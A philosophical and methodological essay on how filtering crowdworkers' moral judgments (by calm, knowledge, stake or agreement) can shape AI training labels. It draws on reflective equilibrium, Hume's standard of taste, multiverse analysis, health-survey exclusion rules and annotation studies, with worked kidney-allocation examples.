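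That could still help on a night when no committee can meet. A builder could also pool the verdicts of many committees, which Demaree-Cotton and colleagues think would probably improve on any one of them. If eleven committees were each right 70% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right about 92% of the time. But committees whose members trained on the same textbooks will share some mistakes.

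A good record on easy cases may not transfer to hard ones. The cases in Meier and colleagues' training data are fairly obvious, such as whether to give an unconscious adult a painful operation that will very probably save their life. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues contrast this with the British case of Charlie Gard, where the question was whether a child should go through three months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable life. The signs of lung cancer are likely to be similar from one patient to the next, but it is much less clear that the right balance between pain and benefit for the adult is also right for the child.

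Track records help with the factual part of a moral judgment. Committee members predict how much pain a treatment will cause or whether the patient will survive it, and these predictions turn out true or false. A builder could prefer judges who predict well, and would have good reason to trust them when the disagreement is about what will happen. But two members may agree on every prediction and still disagree about whether a 2% chance of survival is worth three months of pain, and the builder can't use their forecasting records to decide which of them to believe.

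A builder could study the few people who condemned slavery when nearly everyone around them accepted it, find out what they had in common, and look for judges like them. This method relies on present-day moral views to decide who was right, so it can't support our view of slavery. It could lend some support to a view about euthanasia, for readers willing to assume that the traits that led people to the truth about slavery will also lead them to the truth about euthanasia.

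### Asking for independent support

Richard Brandt thought that good habits in the judge were not enough. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he argued that coherence can justify moral beliefs only if some of them were already credible for other reasons. Kelly and McGrath developed the point in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), with the example of someone who believes that "one is morally required to occasionally kill randomly". The belief could meet all of Rawls's later conditions for a considered judgment, and the person could then reach coherence by revising every other belief that conflicts with it. Kelly and McGrath contrast this with a scientist who starts work on fruit flies with some baseless opinions about them. They say that a scientist who follows the best methods will correct or drop those opinions along the way.

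Kelly and McGrath would therefore admit only judgments that already have something in their favor. Rechnitzer and Schmidt call this a strong filter, and they call a filter that removes only obvious errors, as Rawls's later conditions do, a weak one. A strong filter would give a builder better material, but no one knows how to apply it. Kelly and McGrath conclude that the interesting question is what makes some starting points more reasonable than others, and that reflective equilibrium can't answer it. So a builder who accepts their demand has to appoint someone to certify which judgments have support. This starts the regress of criteria, and it means most of the moral evaluation happens before any worker sees a case.

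In a 2017 chapter, Carl Knight shows why the certifier's job would be awkward. He is very sure that no fellow citizen should starve when someone could prevent it. If a certifier asked him for evidence, he could say that starving people suffer, weaken and die, but these facts alone don't establish that anyone ought to act. A strict certifier would have to reject the judgment, while a lenient one who accepted it as obviously right would be using their own moral sense as the filter.

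Brandt avoided this problem by examining desires instead of moral judgments. He asked which desires a person would keep after repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts, and then which moral code people with those desires would support. No one has to certify a moral judgment. But the procedure is more like a course of therapy than a rating task, and it is hard to imagine a builder putting thousands of crowdworkers through it. It also assumes that a moral code is justified if well-informed people would want it, which is a disputed theory of ethics.

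Rechnitzer and Schmidt deny that a strong filter is necessary, and they give two replies to the example. First, the mere possibility that a strange belief could survive doesn't discredit the method. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle also sounds absurd, but physicists have good reasons to accept it. If the belief about killing survived a full examination, we would by then be able to explain why it had only seemed absurd. Second, the belief would almost certainly not survive, because reflective equilibrium requires much more than consistency. The believer has to find principles that cover a wide range of cases, fit them to independently supported background theories, and answer the arguments of people who disagree. There are many arguments against random killing, such as those from human rights or the Golden Rule, and it is hard to think of even one argument for it whose premises are all believable.

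Knight replies that science gives no better guarantee. He imagines a fruit-fly researcher who believes that God created the flies within the last 10,000 years and that there is a religious duty to ignore all evidence to the contrary. Laboratory methods won't correct this researcher's belief. The comparison isn't quite fair to Kelly and McGrath, who were talking about someone who follows scientific methods impeccably. A person who ignores contrary evidence isn't doing that. But a believer in random killing who ignores every argument against it isn't reasoning impeccably either.

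The reply that the belief would not survive seems right about random killing, but it doesn't help much with the judgments that builders have most reason to worry about. Whatever the filter, the other workers will outvote a single worker who favors random killing, but they won't outvote a prejudice that half the workers share. People who share a prejudice usually have plenty of arguments for it, from premises they find believable. Reflection may still remove the prejudice, but nobody can say in advance that it will. Some defenders of reflective equilibrium therefore keep part of Brandt's demand. *Reflective equilibrium and understanding* (Baumberger and Brun, 2021) requires that enough of the beliefs a person ends up with have some credibility apart from their coherence. Because this requirement applies to the final beliefs, nobody has to certify the judgments a person starts with.

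### Weighing doubtful judgments instead of dropping them

If a certifier can't justify a filter, reflective equilibrium might. The builder would ask, for example, whether the rule "ignore judgments made in anger" fits with everything else we believe about morality, psychology and evidence. Rechnitzer and Schmidt accept that a filter for a particular field could be justified this way. They suggest that the same method could justify treating perceptual beliefs as a starting point in empirical research. But the inquiry that justifies the filter can't use it, so reflective equilibrium must be able to work on unfiltered judgments, and no filter is essential to it.

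The inquiry can still be circular in a less obvious way. Norman Daniels proposed a safeguard, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the independence constraint. A background theory adds support to a moral principle only if the theory doesn't rest on the same judgments that already support the principle. Suppose a builder excludes angry workers because anger distorts judgment. If the evidence for the distortion is that angry workers condemn acts the builder thinks permissible, the theory about anger adds nothing to the builder's opinion of those acts. If the evidence is that angry workers misremember the story, it supports the filter independently.

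Rechnitzer and Schmidt show that a moral filter could be justified, but argue that it probably shouldn't be used. They grant that self-interest and agitation explain many mistakes, and that leaving out the suspect judgments saves time. But each of Rawls's later conditions can remove valuable judgments. The condition about self-interest can exclude people's reports of injustice against themselves. The condition about calm can exclude such reports too, because an emotion may point to something that a calm person overlooks, especially when the victims don't yet have words for what is happening to them. When nearly everyone regarded homosexuality as a sin, a person who doubted that it was wrong may have been hesitant about that judgment. The condition about confidence would then have removed it and kept the confident condemnations.

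Rechnitzer and Schmidt also object more generally to sorting judgments in advance. People who have kept only their confident judgments may be more reluctant to revise them, and reflection is partly creative, so it benefits from varied material. They would admit any judgment that somebody actually holds, if only as a working hypothesis. If someone was angry or had something to gain when making a judgment, that is still a reason to give up that judgment rather than another that conflicts with it. They conclude that it is safer to do without the filter, since this approach has all of its benefits without its risks. They suggest keeping the name "considered judgment" for the judgments that come out at the end of reflection.

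Edward suggests that excluding interested judgments may do less harm than this implies. The person of color in Kelly and McGrath's other example has set aside her own judgment about race, but she could still use the judgment that a university was wrong to fire a man for having a tattoo, since the tattoo was irrelevant to his job. A principle that explains that judgment will also protect her. This works if the remaining judgments are varied enough, and if everyone agrees that skin color is as irrelevant to the job as a tattoo. A racist employer would deny that, and she has set aside the judgment that directly contradicts the employer.

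### What happens when a model learns from the labels

Rechnitzer and Schmidt are writing about a person who keeps thinking. The person admits a doubtful judgment, compares it with others, and later keeps it or throws it out. An ordinary training run doesn't do this. It looks for the model *f* that makes the following total as small as possible:

total error = *w*₁ × error on label 1 + *w*₂ × error on label 2 + …

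Each *w* is a weight that sets how much a label counts. The labels stay fixed, and only the model changes. With no filter, every weight is 1, so an angry worker's hasty verdict affects the model as much as a careful one. Rechnitzer and Schmidt wanted people to let in doubtful judgments and then examine them. A builder who drops the filter after reading their work, and changes nothing else, lets in the doubtful judgments without examining them.

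The builder could imitate the examination by giving doubtful labels a smaller weight. In the invented example from the first section, 60 workers called an act permissible and 40 called it wrong. Thirty of the 60 failed the filter, but only four of the 40 did. The table shows the result of keeping the failed labels at various weights.

| Weight of a label that fails | Total for "permissible" | Total for "wrong" | Share for "permissible" |
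|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the filter) | 30 | 36 | 45% |
| 0.25 | 37.5 | 37 | 50.3% |
| 0.5 | 45 | 38 | 54% |
| 1 (no filter) | 60 | 40 | 60% |

The majority changes at a weight of about 0.23, so someone has to choose between 0.2 and 0.3, and the data can't determine which is right. Giving every doubtful label the same weight is also a crude substitute for reflection, which might show that an angry judgment is the most perceptive of all or should be the first to be discarded.

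The argument against filtering applies better to the work before training. A builder can keep every label, and whatever is known about the worker's mood, confidence and stake, and have people examine the conflicts among the labels. The builder can then train a model on the result, see where its answers are surprising, go back to the labels and train again. Together, the people and the model would be doing something like reflective equilibrium, though only the people would make revisions.

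Checking each of the 1.7 million labels that Delphi's builders collected would take one person about 14 years of full-time work, at a minute per label. Rechnitzer and Schmidt leave open whether a filter may be acceptable as a shortcut in inquiries under severe time pressure, and say that moral philosophy isn't usually one of those. Builders of datasets often do face such pressure, so they can fairly use this exception, but it justifies the filter only as a way to finish the job. It gives no reason to think that the discarded labels were worse, so it doesn't make the model's agreement with a moral theory count as support for that theory.

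### Accepting the circle

Some philosophers would say the builder should stop looking for support outside the circle. Nelson Goodman took this position on logic in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He argued that we justify an inference by showing that it follows the rules, and the rules by showing that they fit the inferences we accept. We change a rule if it permits an inference we refuse to accept, and we give up an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to change. Goodman agreed that this was circular, but he thought the circle was a good one and that the agreement reached between rules and inferences was the only justification either needed.

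A builder could adjust filters and labels in the same way. Suppose a rule against interested judges removes every worker who has experienced discrimination. The builder finds this unacceptable and narrows the rule to exclude only people with money at stake. Later, the builder discovers that a verdict they like came almost entirely from workers with money at stake, and gives up the verdict. Both changes seem sensible, and a filter revised this way is likely to be better than one written quickly.

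The usual objection is that people can reach agreement on a mistake. Many gamblers think that after a run of reds, black is due. The philosopher Stephen Stich argued that such people could make their inferences and rules consistent with each other and still reason badly. According to Rechnitzer and Schmidt, Catherine Elgin replied that a sufficiently wide equilibrium must also include the rules of inference that people have worked out together, which expose the fallacy. Her reply is convincing for gambling, where probability theory is available and the gambler keeps losing money, but moral philosophers have no equally well-established rules to appeal to.

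A builder who narrows a rule because it removed verdicts that seemed right is choosing the filter by which verdicts it keeps. This is harmless, and perhaps unavoidable, for a person working out what to believe. It becomes verdict circularity if the builder then trains a model on the filtered labels and cites the model's agreement with the builder's view as new evidence. The builder already used those labels to reach that view, so they can't count as support for it again.

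David Hume faced a similar circle in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). He thought that beauty is a matter of feeling, but also that anyone who ranks a minor poet with Milton is plainly wrong. So he let good critics, whom he called true judges, set the standard. They have delicate taste, practice, experience in comparing works, freedom from prejudice, and good sense. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, takes up the standard complaint of circularity, which the philosopher Peter Kivy set out in three steps: good works are the ones good critics approve of, good critics are the ones with the five qualities, and the critics with the five qualities are the ones who approve of good works.

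Kivy thought he could break most of this circle. We can recognize good sense and freedom from prejudice by how someone handles facts, without asking what they think of Milton. Kivy hoped to recognize delicacy by looking for people who are emotionally sensitive in general, so only practice and comparison would depend on knowing which works are good. Windsor thinks delicacy is a bigger problem than Kivy realized. Hume advised people with strong emotions to develop a delicate taste as a remedy for the trouble those emotions caused, which suggests that many of them lacked one.

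Windsor finds Hume's answer to the circularity problem in a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel. One notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather thong. Windsor argues that, for Hume, works that have pleased people in many countries over many centuries play the part of the key in art. People can derive rough rules from these works about what counts as a beauty or a flaw. Those who notice small beauties and flaws that others miss have delicate taste, and their opinions can then settle how to judge other works. This isn't circular, because nobody consulted the critics to find out which works had lasted.

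Dataset builders have such a key for some errors. If a worker says that the seller in a story was lying, anyone can reread the story and check. But long approval is a poor guide to whether an act is right. Slavery passed the test of time for thousands of years. Hume's defenders could answer, correctly, that it never had everyone's approval, since the slaves were not consulted. But then somebody has to decide whose approval counts, which is the question the filter was supposed to answer. Windsor acknowledges that the test has problems even in art. Caravaggio's paintings were out of favor from the middle of the seventeenth century until the early twentieth.

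Kivy also accused Hume of an infinite regress, because calling someone's sense "good" already expresses approval of it. Windsor answers that we can measure good sense against facts, but admits that this leaves open why good sense makes someone a better critic. Good sense may not always help, since people may best appreciate some dance music while drunk. Hume relied on everyone agreeing about which qualities a critic should have. The same question arises about calm in moral judges. Most people would include it among the qualities a judge should have, but Rechnitzer and Schmidt give reasons to leave it out.

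James Noxon defended the circle as a fair description of how taste develops. Works survive because experts protect them, and people become known as experts by appreciating those works. Windsor replies that this may be good history, but it doesn't show what Hume wanted to show, which is that some people's taste really is better. Online labor markets can work similarly. Workers earn high approval ratings by giving answers that clients accept, and clients then trust their answers because of those ratings. A high rating is a sign of care if the earlier tasks were transcribing receipts, but if they were labeling moral cases, it may mostly be a sign that the worker agrees with previous clients.

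### Settling for what reasonable people can accept

A builder might also give up the claim that the filter leads to the truth. Rawls took a similar step in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He argued that people in a free society will always disagree about religion and morality, so political principles should rest on an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different outlooks accept the same principles, each for their own reasons. A considered judgment can fail this standard. Rechnitzer and Schmidt give the example of a utilitarian who judges calmly, confidently and without self-interest that an act is good insofar as it maximizes well-being. This judgment meets all of Rawls's later conditions for a considered judgment, but people with other outlooks don't share it, so it can't be part of the consensus.

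On this approach, the builder would defend a filter by showing that, for example, utilitarians, Kantians, Catholics and Muslims could all accept it. This standard is attractive for a system that will answer questions from all of them. It would easily allow the builder to exclude workers who never read the case, but not workers who believe in God. The builder also doesn't need to settle which outlook is correct, or even whether there are moral truths.

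Not everyone will accept even a modest filter, so Rawls asks only for the agreement of reasonable people. Roughly, these are people who are willing to live with others on fair terms and who recognize that sincere and intelligent people can disagree. In *The Insularity of the Reasonable* (1998), the philosopher David Estlund asked what entitles this group to decide. Reasonable people's agreement that principles must be acceptable to reasonable people can't show that they are the right group to ask, because many other groups could agree on the same kind of rule for themselves. For example, the members of a sect might all accept the rule that a principle is legitimate only if every member of the sect can accept it. That rule would pass its own test as well as Rawls's does. Estlund concluded that defenders of Rawls's approach have to claim that their rule is true, not merely that reasonable people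 accept it.

A builder can make that claim, but it commits the builder to the moral premise that the people whose acceptance matters are those willing to cooperate fairly. Far more people accept this premise than accept utilitarianism. The justification therefore has the same weakness as the appeal to people's own standards, which works only as far as people share those standards. And if reasonable people do accept the filter, that is a reason to think the model is suitable for public use, but not a reason to think its verdicts are true.

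### Whether the designer can lose

Each of these defenses depends on a premise that someone could dispute, but that doesn't mean all filters are equally circular. A practical way to compare them is to check whether the procedure could return a verdict that its designer rejects, and whether the designer would then have to revise something. Circularity does less damage when both are true.

Suppose a builder believes that selling a kidney is wrong and decides that only workers who pass a ten-question quiz on the risks of the operation should judge the matter. Of those who pass, 70% say that the sale is permissible. The builder could become less sure that it is wrong, or could decide that the quiz was bad and replace it. Replacing the quiz is legitimate if the builder would have done the same after a welcome result. But if the builder keeps lengthening the quiz until most of the workers who pass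 condemn the sale, the method is as circular as dropping everyone who says "permissible", because the builder would not have accepted any other result.

According to Weissbord, Hare made this complaint about Rawls. He thought the structure of Rawls's theory was "tailored at every point" to fit Rawls's own intuitions, so it was no surprise that the results fitted them too. If they hadn't, Hare said, Rawls would have altered the theory. The complaint has some force, but altering the theory is also a revision, and Rawls held that even our firmest convictions are only provisionally fixed. A designer who only ever adjusts the filter doesn't pass the test, because passing requires giving up something that matters, such as a principle or a confident verdict.

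This is harder to do alone, because philosophers who test a principle against their own intuitions may have acquired those intuitions from the principle. The political theorist Alice Baderin argued in 2017 for using the public's judgments about cases instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a philosopher who follows this advice may still reject those judgments, but that one who persistently refuses to adapt is not using the method sincerely. Builders who collect labels from strangers have an advantage here, but they lose some of it with every filter that brings the remaining labels closer to their own views.

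The chance that the procedure will reject a builder's view also matters, because a procedure that almost never rejects it is little better than one that never can. Suppose a builder gives even odds that an act is wrong, and the procedure has a 95% chance of returning the verdict "wrong" if it is. How much that verdict should raise the builder's confidence depends on how often the procedure would return it if the act were permissible.

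| Chance of the verdict "wrong" if the act is permissible | Confidence that the act is wrong after that verdict |
|---|---|
| 20% | 83% |
| 80% | 54% |
| 95% | 50% |

In the bottom row, the designer loses one time in twenty, but the verdict carries no information because it is equally likely whether the designer is right or wrong. A coin toss is just as uninformative, although its designer loses half the time. So it is not enough that the designer can lose. The builder also needs a reason to think that the procedure goes against the designer more often when the designer is wrong. Nobody can measure these chances for a disputed moral question, but a builder can often tell which of two filters leaves more room for an unwelcome answer. For example, a quiz on surgical risks leaves more room than a questionnaire on whether the body is sacred.

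## Testing how far the filter decides the answer

A builder who has kept the raw judgments can at least measure how much the labels depend on the filter by applying many reasonable filters and comparing the results. If they all give a case the same label, the choice among them doesn't matter for that case. If the labels differ, any claim about what considered judges think of the case partly reflects the builder's choice of filter.

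1. **Keep everything.** The builder stores every judgment, including those a filter would discard, with whatever they know about the person who gave it.
2. **Write several filters before looking at the verdicts.** Each should be one that a competent builder might have used. If a rule contains a vague phrase such as "personal stake", each reasonable reading becomes a separate filter.
3. **Apply each filter to the same raw judgments.** The builder tries the rules alone and in combination.
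4. **Count the labels that change.** For each filter, the builder reports the share of cases whose majority label differs from the unfiltered one.
5. **Look at the people each filter dropped.** The builder checks what they have in common and how they answered.

Changed labels have to be counted case by case, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in a total. If a filter turns 50 of 1,000 labels from "permissible" to "wrong" and another 50 from "wrong" to "permissible", the share of "wrong" labels stays the same even though a tenth of the labels have changed. Most of those changes may concern a single subject, such as euthanasia.

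Few builders keep the data this test needs. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) considered 22 datasets for studying spam filters, which remove people who click through a task without doing it properly. Only two still had both several answers per question and the answers of known spammers. Filters can remove many people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset whose builders removed more than 350 annotators for failing multiple checks. Some checks tested attention, but auditors also graded the reasons annotators gave for their choices, and an auditor may give an unfamiliar reason a low grade.

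### A kidney list with two kinds of stake

Suppose 200 people judge whether past heavy drinking should lower a patient's place on the waiting list for a kidney, and 120 say yes. The builder has written three rules for filtering the judges. The first requires them to pass a quiz on kidney disease and the waiting list. The other two are different readings of "no personal stake". One drops people with alcohol dependence in the family, and the other drops people with a relative on the list who would move up if heavy drinkers moved down. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that neither of these two rules drops anyone who passes the quiz and is also dropped by the other.

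| Filter | Yes | No | Share "yes" | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 80 | 60% | Yes |
| Quiz | 70 | 66 | 51.5% | Yes |
| Quiz, and no alcohol dependence in the family | 62 | 38 | 62% | Yes |
| Quiz, and no relative who would move up | 40 | 63 | 38.8% | No |
| Quiz, and both rules about a stake | 32 | 35 | 47.8% | No |

The quiz removes 50 people who said yes and 14 who said no, which nearly eliminates the "yes" majority. The rule about alcohol dependence then removes eight who said yes and 28 who said no, so that majority grows again. The rule about relatives removes 30 who said yes and only three who said no, and the label flips to "no". In the odds formula, the alcohol rule multiplies the odds of "yes" by 1.54, and the relatives rule then multiplies them by 0.56.

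Two builders could each choose a rule before looking at any verdicts and still report opposite majorities. One who stopped at the third row could report that 62% of informed people with no personal stake would move heavy drinkers down the list, while one who had read the phrase the other way could report, in the same words, that 61% of such people would not.

Dropping people always changes the numbers a little, so the builder should check whether chance could explain the flip. If the builder dropped 33 of the 100 people in the third row at random, the label would flip less than once in 5,000 tries. The flip therefore depends on which people the rule removes, not just how many.

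People also change their minds. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people to choose between the same pairs of imaginary kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On pairs that divided people, respondents departed from their own usual choice about 10% to 18% of the time on average. If each of the 67 people in the bottom row had a 15% chance of giving the other answer on another day, "yes" would win a little over a third of the time, so that row is effectively a tie. Asking again would reverse the label in either of the two rows above it less than 2% of the time.

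A rule that drops inconsistent people would favor those who decide by one or two facts. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger study of the same kind, in which past drinking was one of eight facts about each patient. People who took more of these facts into account answered less consistently, and everyone was less consistent on pairs they found difficult. The researchers also filtered their own participants. Of the 1,410 who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks, and the results cover the 404 of those who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

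The last step is to look at the people the rules removed. Of the 36 with alcohol dependence in the family, 28 said no. They may have been protecting their relatives, or they may know from experience how little control a dependent drinker has. A builder who believes the second explanation would count that experience as knowledge, like a pass on the quiz, and would want to hear more from these people. Of the 33 with a relative who would move up, 30 said yes, and self-interest is the obvious explanation. But the rule that removed them is one-sided, because it keeps anyone whose relative would move down. The bottom row comes closest to treating both kinds of family alike, and its split is nearly even, so the most defensible label for this case is probably "divided".

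### Multiverse analysis

Psychologists have used a test like this for about a decade. Steegen et al. (2016) proposed a "multiverse analysis," in which researchers who could reasonably prepare their data in several ways run the analysis on every version and report all the results.

Steegen et al. used as their example two studies by Durante, Rae and Griskevicius, which had reported that women's religious and political attitudes vary with the menstrual cycle. The studies reported that on fertile days single women were less religious and women in relationships were more religious. Durante and colleagues had to decide which days count as fertile, how to estimate the date of the next period, who counts as single, and whether to exclude women with irregular cycles or uncertain dates. Steegen et al. collected alternatives to these choices, where possible from Durante's other papers, and combined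 them. Removing inconsistent combinations left 120 versions of the data for the first study (275 women) and 210 for the second (502 women).

In the first study, the effect on religiosity was statistically significant in only seven of the 120 versions, including the published one. In the second study, the effect on religiosity was significant in 42% of versions and the effect on voting preferences in 46%.

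Much of the variation in the second study came from one answer option. Women could describe themselves as "dating or involved with only one partner", which could mean either single or in a relationship. The effect on social attitudes was significant in nearly every version when Steegen et al. counted these women as single, and in none when they counted them as being in a relationship. Steegen et al. advised researchers to write a clearer question, which would have cut the number of versions to 40 and 70. "No personal stake" is ambiguous in the same way. A dataset builder could ask workers exactly how a policy would affect them and their families, but would still have to decide which effects disqualify a judge.

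Registering one filter in advance doesn't replace this test, as Steegen et al. point out, because it doesn't show the results of the other reasonable choices.

Some results hold up better than others when the analysis changes. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) reran a published study in 3,072 versions, and only six (0.2%) matched the original on all four outcomes. Matching all four is a strict standard, and about 20% of versions matched on each communication outcome considered separately. In *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), by contrast, a multiverse analysis of a study that used machine learning to classify text mostly gave effects in the same direction as the original.

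Running thousands of versions of an analysis used to take a lot of work, but AI agents can now do most of it. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) used agents to carry out 4,946 analyses, and an automated auditor passed 67% of them. The auditor rejected analyses far more often when the agents had been told to look for confirmation of a hypothesis. For one model, the rejection rate rose from 29% under neutral instructions to 84% under the most slanted ones. So the auditor was also a filter with unequal pass rates, though one that few people would object to.

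If there are only a few rules, the builder can find the influential one by removing each in turn. When there are dozens, researchers often fit a statistical model that predicts the result from the choices. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) warns that a model that fits the results poorly can lead researchers to misjudge which choices matter.

In *Multicurious*, a guide to the method, Short et al. (2026) observe that researchers can usually defend their choices but seldom base them on a strong theory. A builder filtering moral labels often does have a theory, which is a problem because it may be the theory in dispute. For example, someone who thinks morality is impartial won't see the choice between the two readings of "personal stake" as arbitrary.

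### Deleting "irrational" answers in health surveys

Health economists have argued about such filters for decades. They ask members of the public to value states of health, and the averages help health services decide which treatments are worth paying for. In one common method, the time trade-off, people say how many years in full health they would accept in place of a longer life in poor health. Someone who would accept seven healthy years instead of ten years with severe pain gives severe pain a value of 0.7. A negative value means the person considers the state worse than being dead.

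Researchers often exclude answers that look irrational, but disagree widely about which ones do. Engel, Bansback and colleagues (2016), in *Exclusion Criteria in National Health State Valuation Studies*, reviewed 76 analyses and found that the share of respondents excluded ranged from none to 65%. Those excluded were more likely to be older, less educated and less healthy, although the surveys were supposed to represent whole nations and people in poor health have the most direct knowledge of what it is like. *In search of a ‘pan-European value set’* reports that the rules also vary between countries, so differences in filtering may partly explain why two countries' values differ.

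Some of the deleted answers express a moral view. In many surveys, a large group of people refuse to give up any years of life, and some researchers exclude them. *Time trade-off*, a review of the method, objects that for some people the value of life approaches infinity. Excluding those people and then reporting how much life the public would trade for better health comes close to verdict circularity, because the result leaves out the people who would trade none.

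Lancsar and Louviere (2006), in *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments*, examined surveys in which people choose between options that differ in several features. Researchers had deleted the answers of people who seemed to prefer less of a good thing to more, and of people who always decided by a single feature. Lancsar and Louviere argued that some answers labelled "irrational" are not, and that deleting them may remove genuine preferences, bias the sample and leave too few answers for precise estimates. In a survey about kidney patients, for example, a person who always chooses the sicker patient may believe that only need matters, rather than be avoiding the effort of comparing the patients.

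In *Rationalising the 'irrational'*, Ryan, Watson and Entwistle had survey respondents think aloud as they made their choices, to compare their reasoning with what tests of rationality assume. A dataset builder could do the same with a sample of the people a filter is about to drop.

Extreme answers raise a similar problem. In *Exclusion Criteria as Measurements I*, Dewitt, Fischhoff and colleagues (2019) found that people who give very high or very low values differ systematically from other respondents, and concluded that rules against careless answers may remove deliberate but unusual ones. In a companion paper, *Exclusion Criteria as Measurements II* (2019), they applied eight common exclusion rules to a survey of 1,164 Americans. The effects differed across aspects of health, so the choice of rule could change the apparent value of treating one condition relative to another.

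A filter can also change some conclusions but not others. *Estimation of Health State Utility Values in Fabry Disease*, a study of a rare inherited illness, tried seven alternative exclusion rules. The average values kept the same logical pattern across health states under all seven. But values below zero disappeared under two of them, so whether the survey found any state worse than death depended on the rule. One of those two rules dropped everyone who did not rate pain as the least severe state, so its results can't be evidence that the public rates pain that way.

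Researchers often discover that a rule is too strict only after applying it. In *Assessment of health state utilities in dermatology*, the researchers expected people to give the worst possible skin condition the lowest value. Nearly half of those whose answers varied at all did not, so the researchers tried looser versions of the rule and settled on one that tolerated small reversals. This was sensible, since a test of basic understanding that half of people fail is probably a bad test. But someone building training data could also loosen a rule to keep a judgment they favor, so it helps to report the results under both the strict and the loose rule.

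### Changing the annotators and retraining the model

Even spam filters, which are meant to remove only careless annotators, can distort the average ratings. Fleisig and colleagues tested three common methods that score people by their answers alone, mostly by how well they agree with everyone else. In one dataset, 123 people each rated the same 350 items for harmful language, and the dataset's builders had identified 19 of them as spammers from several kinds of evidence. The methods worked best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2% to 4% of people. When they removed more than about 5%, the average ratings drifted away from those of the genuine annotators. In the other dataset, a survey of 207 crowdworkers, none of the methods separated spammers from genuine workers more accurately than removing nobody.

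Most of the real spammers' answers looked like everyone else's, and the spammers who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. The methods assume instead that spammers answer at random. Someone who always clicks the most popular answer will agree with the crowd more often than a careful dissenter, so a filter based on agreement may keep the spammer and remove the dissenter.

In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) try to avoid this by using information about annotators' backgrounds. Their method removes erratic labels but keeps disagreements between groups, and models trained on the result did better than models trained on labels combined in the usual ways. The method depends on which backgrounds the builder records. Labels from a thoughtful person whose view doesn't match any recorded group's may still look like noise.

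Filters can also change how a trained model behaves. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate AI responses to prompts about gender. They trained seven models on the toxicity ratings, using five methods of handling disagreement between raters, and measured how much each method reduced the toxicity of the models' responses.

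| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each response | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
| The first rater's answer only | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Requiring full agreement, a stricter version of the four-out-of-five rule, removed most of the effect, perhaps partly because it left so little data. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the 1,761 responses, so only about 260 would remain. But the amount of data can't explain all the results in the table. Averaging and majority voting both leave at most one rating per response, yet averaging did much better. An average still reflects the dissenting rating that a two-to-one vote discards.

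Ali and colleagues also trained models on ratings from one group at a time. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. This difference is much smaller than the one between keeping every rating and requiring full agreement, although the two experiments aren't strictly comparable. A builder who recruits a balanced group of raters and then filters for agreement can still lose much of what they contributed.

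A summary result can stay the same even when many of the labels behind it change. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) used data in which expert annotators and ordinary crowdworkers compared the same pairs of responses from two AI models and said which was better. Among the 2,885 comparisons on which each group was internally unanimous, the two groups gave different labels to 23.6% and picked opposite winners in 9.2%. But the ranking of the six models was identical whichever group's labels Jha used.

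Jha shows that the ranking stayed the same partly by chance. Resampling the data changed at least one model's place 28% of the time, and Jha estimates that with twenty models a change would be almost certain. A stable ranking is even less reassuring for someone building moral training data, because a model learns from the individual labels. The data were judgments of quality, so the percentages may not apply to moral cases.

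The choice of labels matters for testing as well as for training. In *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026), the same work by one annotator on a multilingual benchmark scored anywhere from 84.54 to 91.62, depending on whose labels served as the answer key. A model's score on a moral benchmark could change in the same way if the benchmark's builder changed the filter.

Even one person's labels may depend on when the person gave them. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) sets out to compare models trained on labels from the beginning and the end of the same people's work, and to examine whether changes over time come from growing competence, noise or a shift in worldview. A builder who discards everyone's early labels as practice assumes that the changes come from growing competence.

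How much a changed label matters also depends on what the system does with it. Freedman and colleagues gave their simulated kidney exchange two very different sets of weights that ranked the patients in the same order, and the exchange matched nearly the same patients both times. In such a system, a filter that raises support for a patient from 60% to 70% may make no difference unless it also changes the ranking, which could decide who gets a kidney.

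### What the test can't settle

If every filter gives the same label, the builder has shown only that the choice among those filters didn't matter. The filters may all share an assumption. In the kidney example, none of them would give extra weight to people who have lived with an alcoholic, and all of them rely on the same wording of the question. Adding more filters for calm, knowledge and attention also wouldn't remove a prejudice that nearly everyone shares.

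Steegen et al. acknowledge that listing the reasonable options takes judgment and that different researchers will list different ones. A builder can reduce this problem by asking someone who expects the opposite verdict to write some of the filters. This makes it harder for the builder to leave out a filter that would have changed the verdict, though the list may still miss some serious views.

If the filters give different labels, the test doesn't show which filter is right. Taking the majority label doesn't settle it either. Three of the five rows in the kidney table have the label "yes", but the builder could add three more rows by requiring a different quiz score in each, and the count would then depend on how many versions of the quiz the builder had thought of. An average also depends on which rows are included. The average share of "yes" is 52% across all five rows and 50% without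 the unfiltered row.

It is better for the builder to keep the cases on which the filters disagree, record the results under each filter, and argue about the rule that changes the result. Dropping those cases would be another agreement check and would hide the disagreement. In the kidney example, people would have to argue about whether living with an alcoholic gives someone a stake in the question or knowledge that other judges lack. They can't settle that by more counting, but they can use the counts to find which disagreement to work on.

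## Publishing the filter criteria and what that changes

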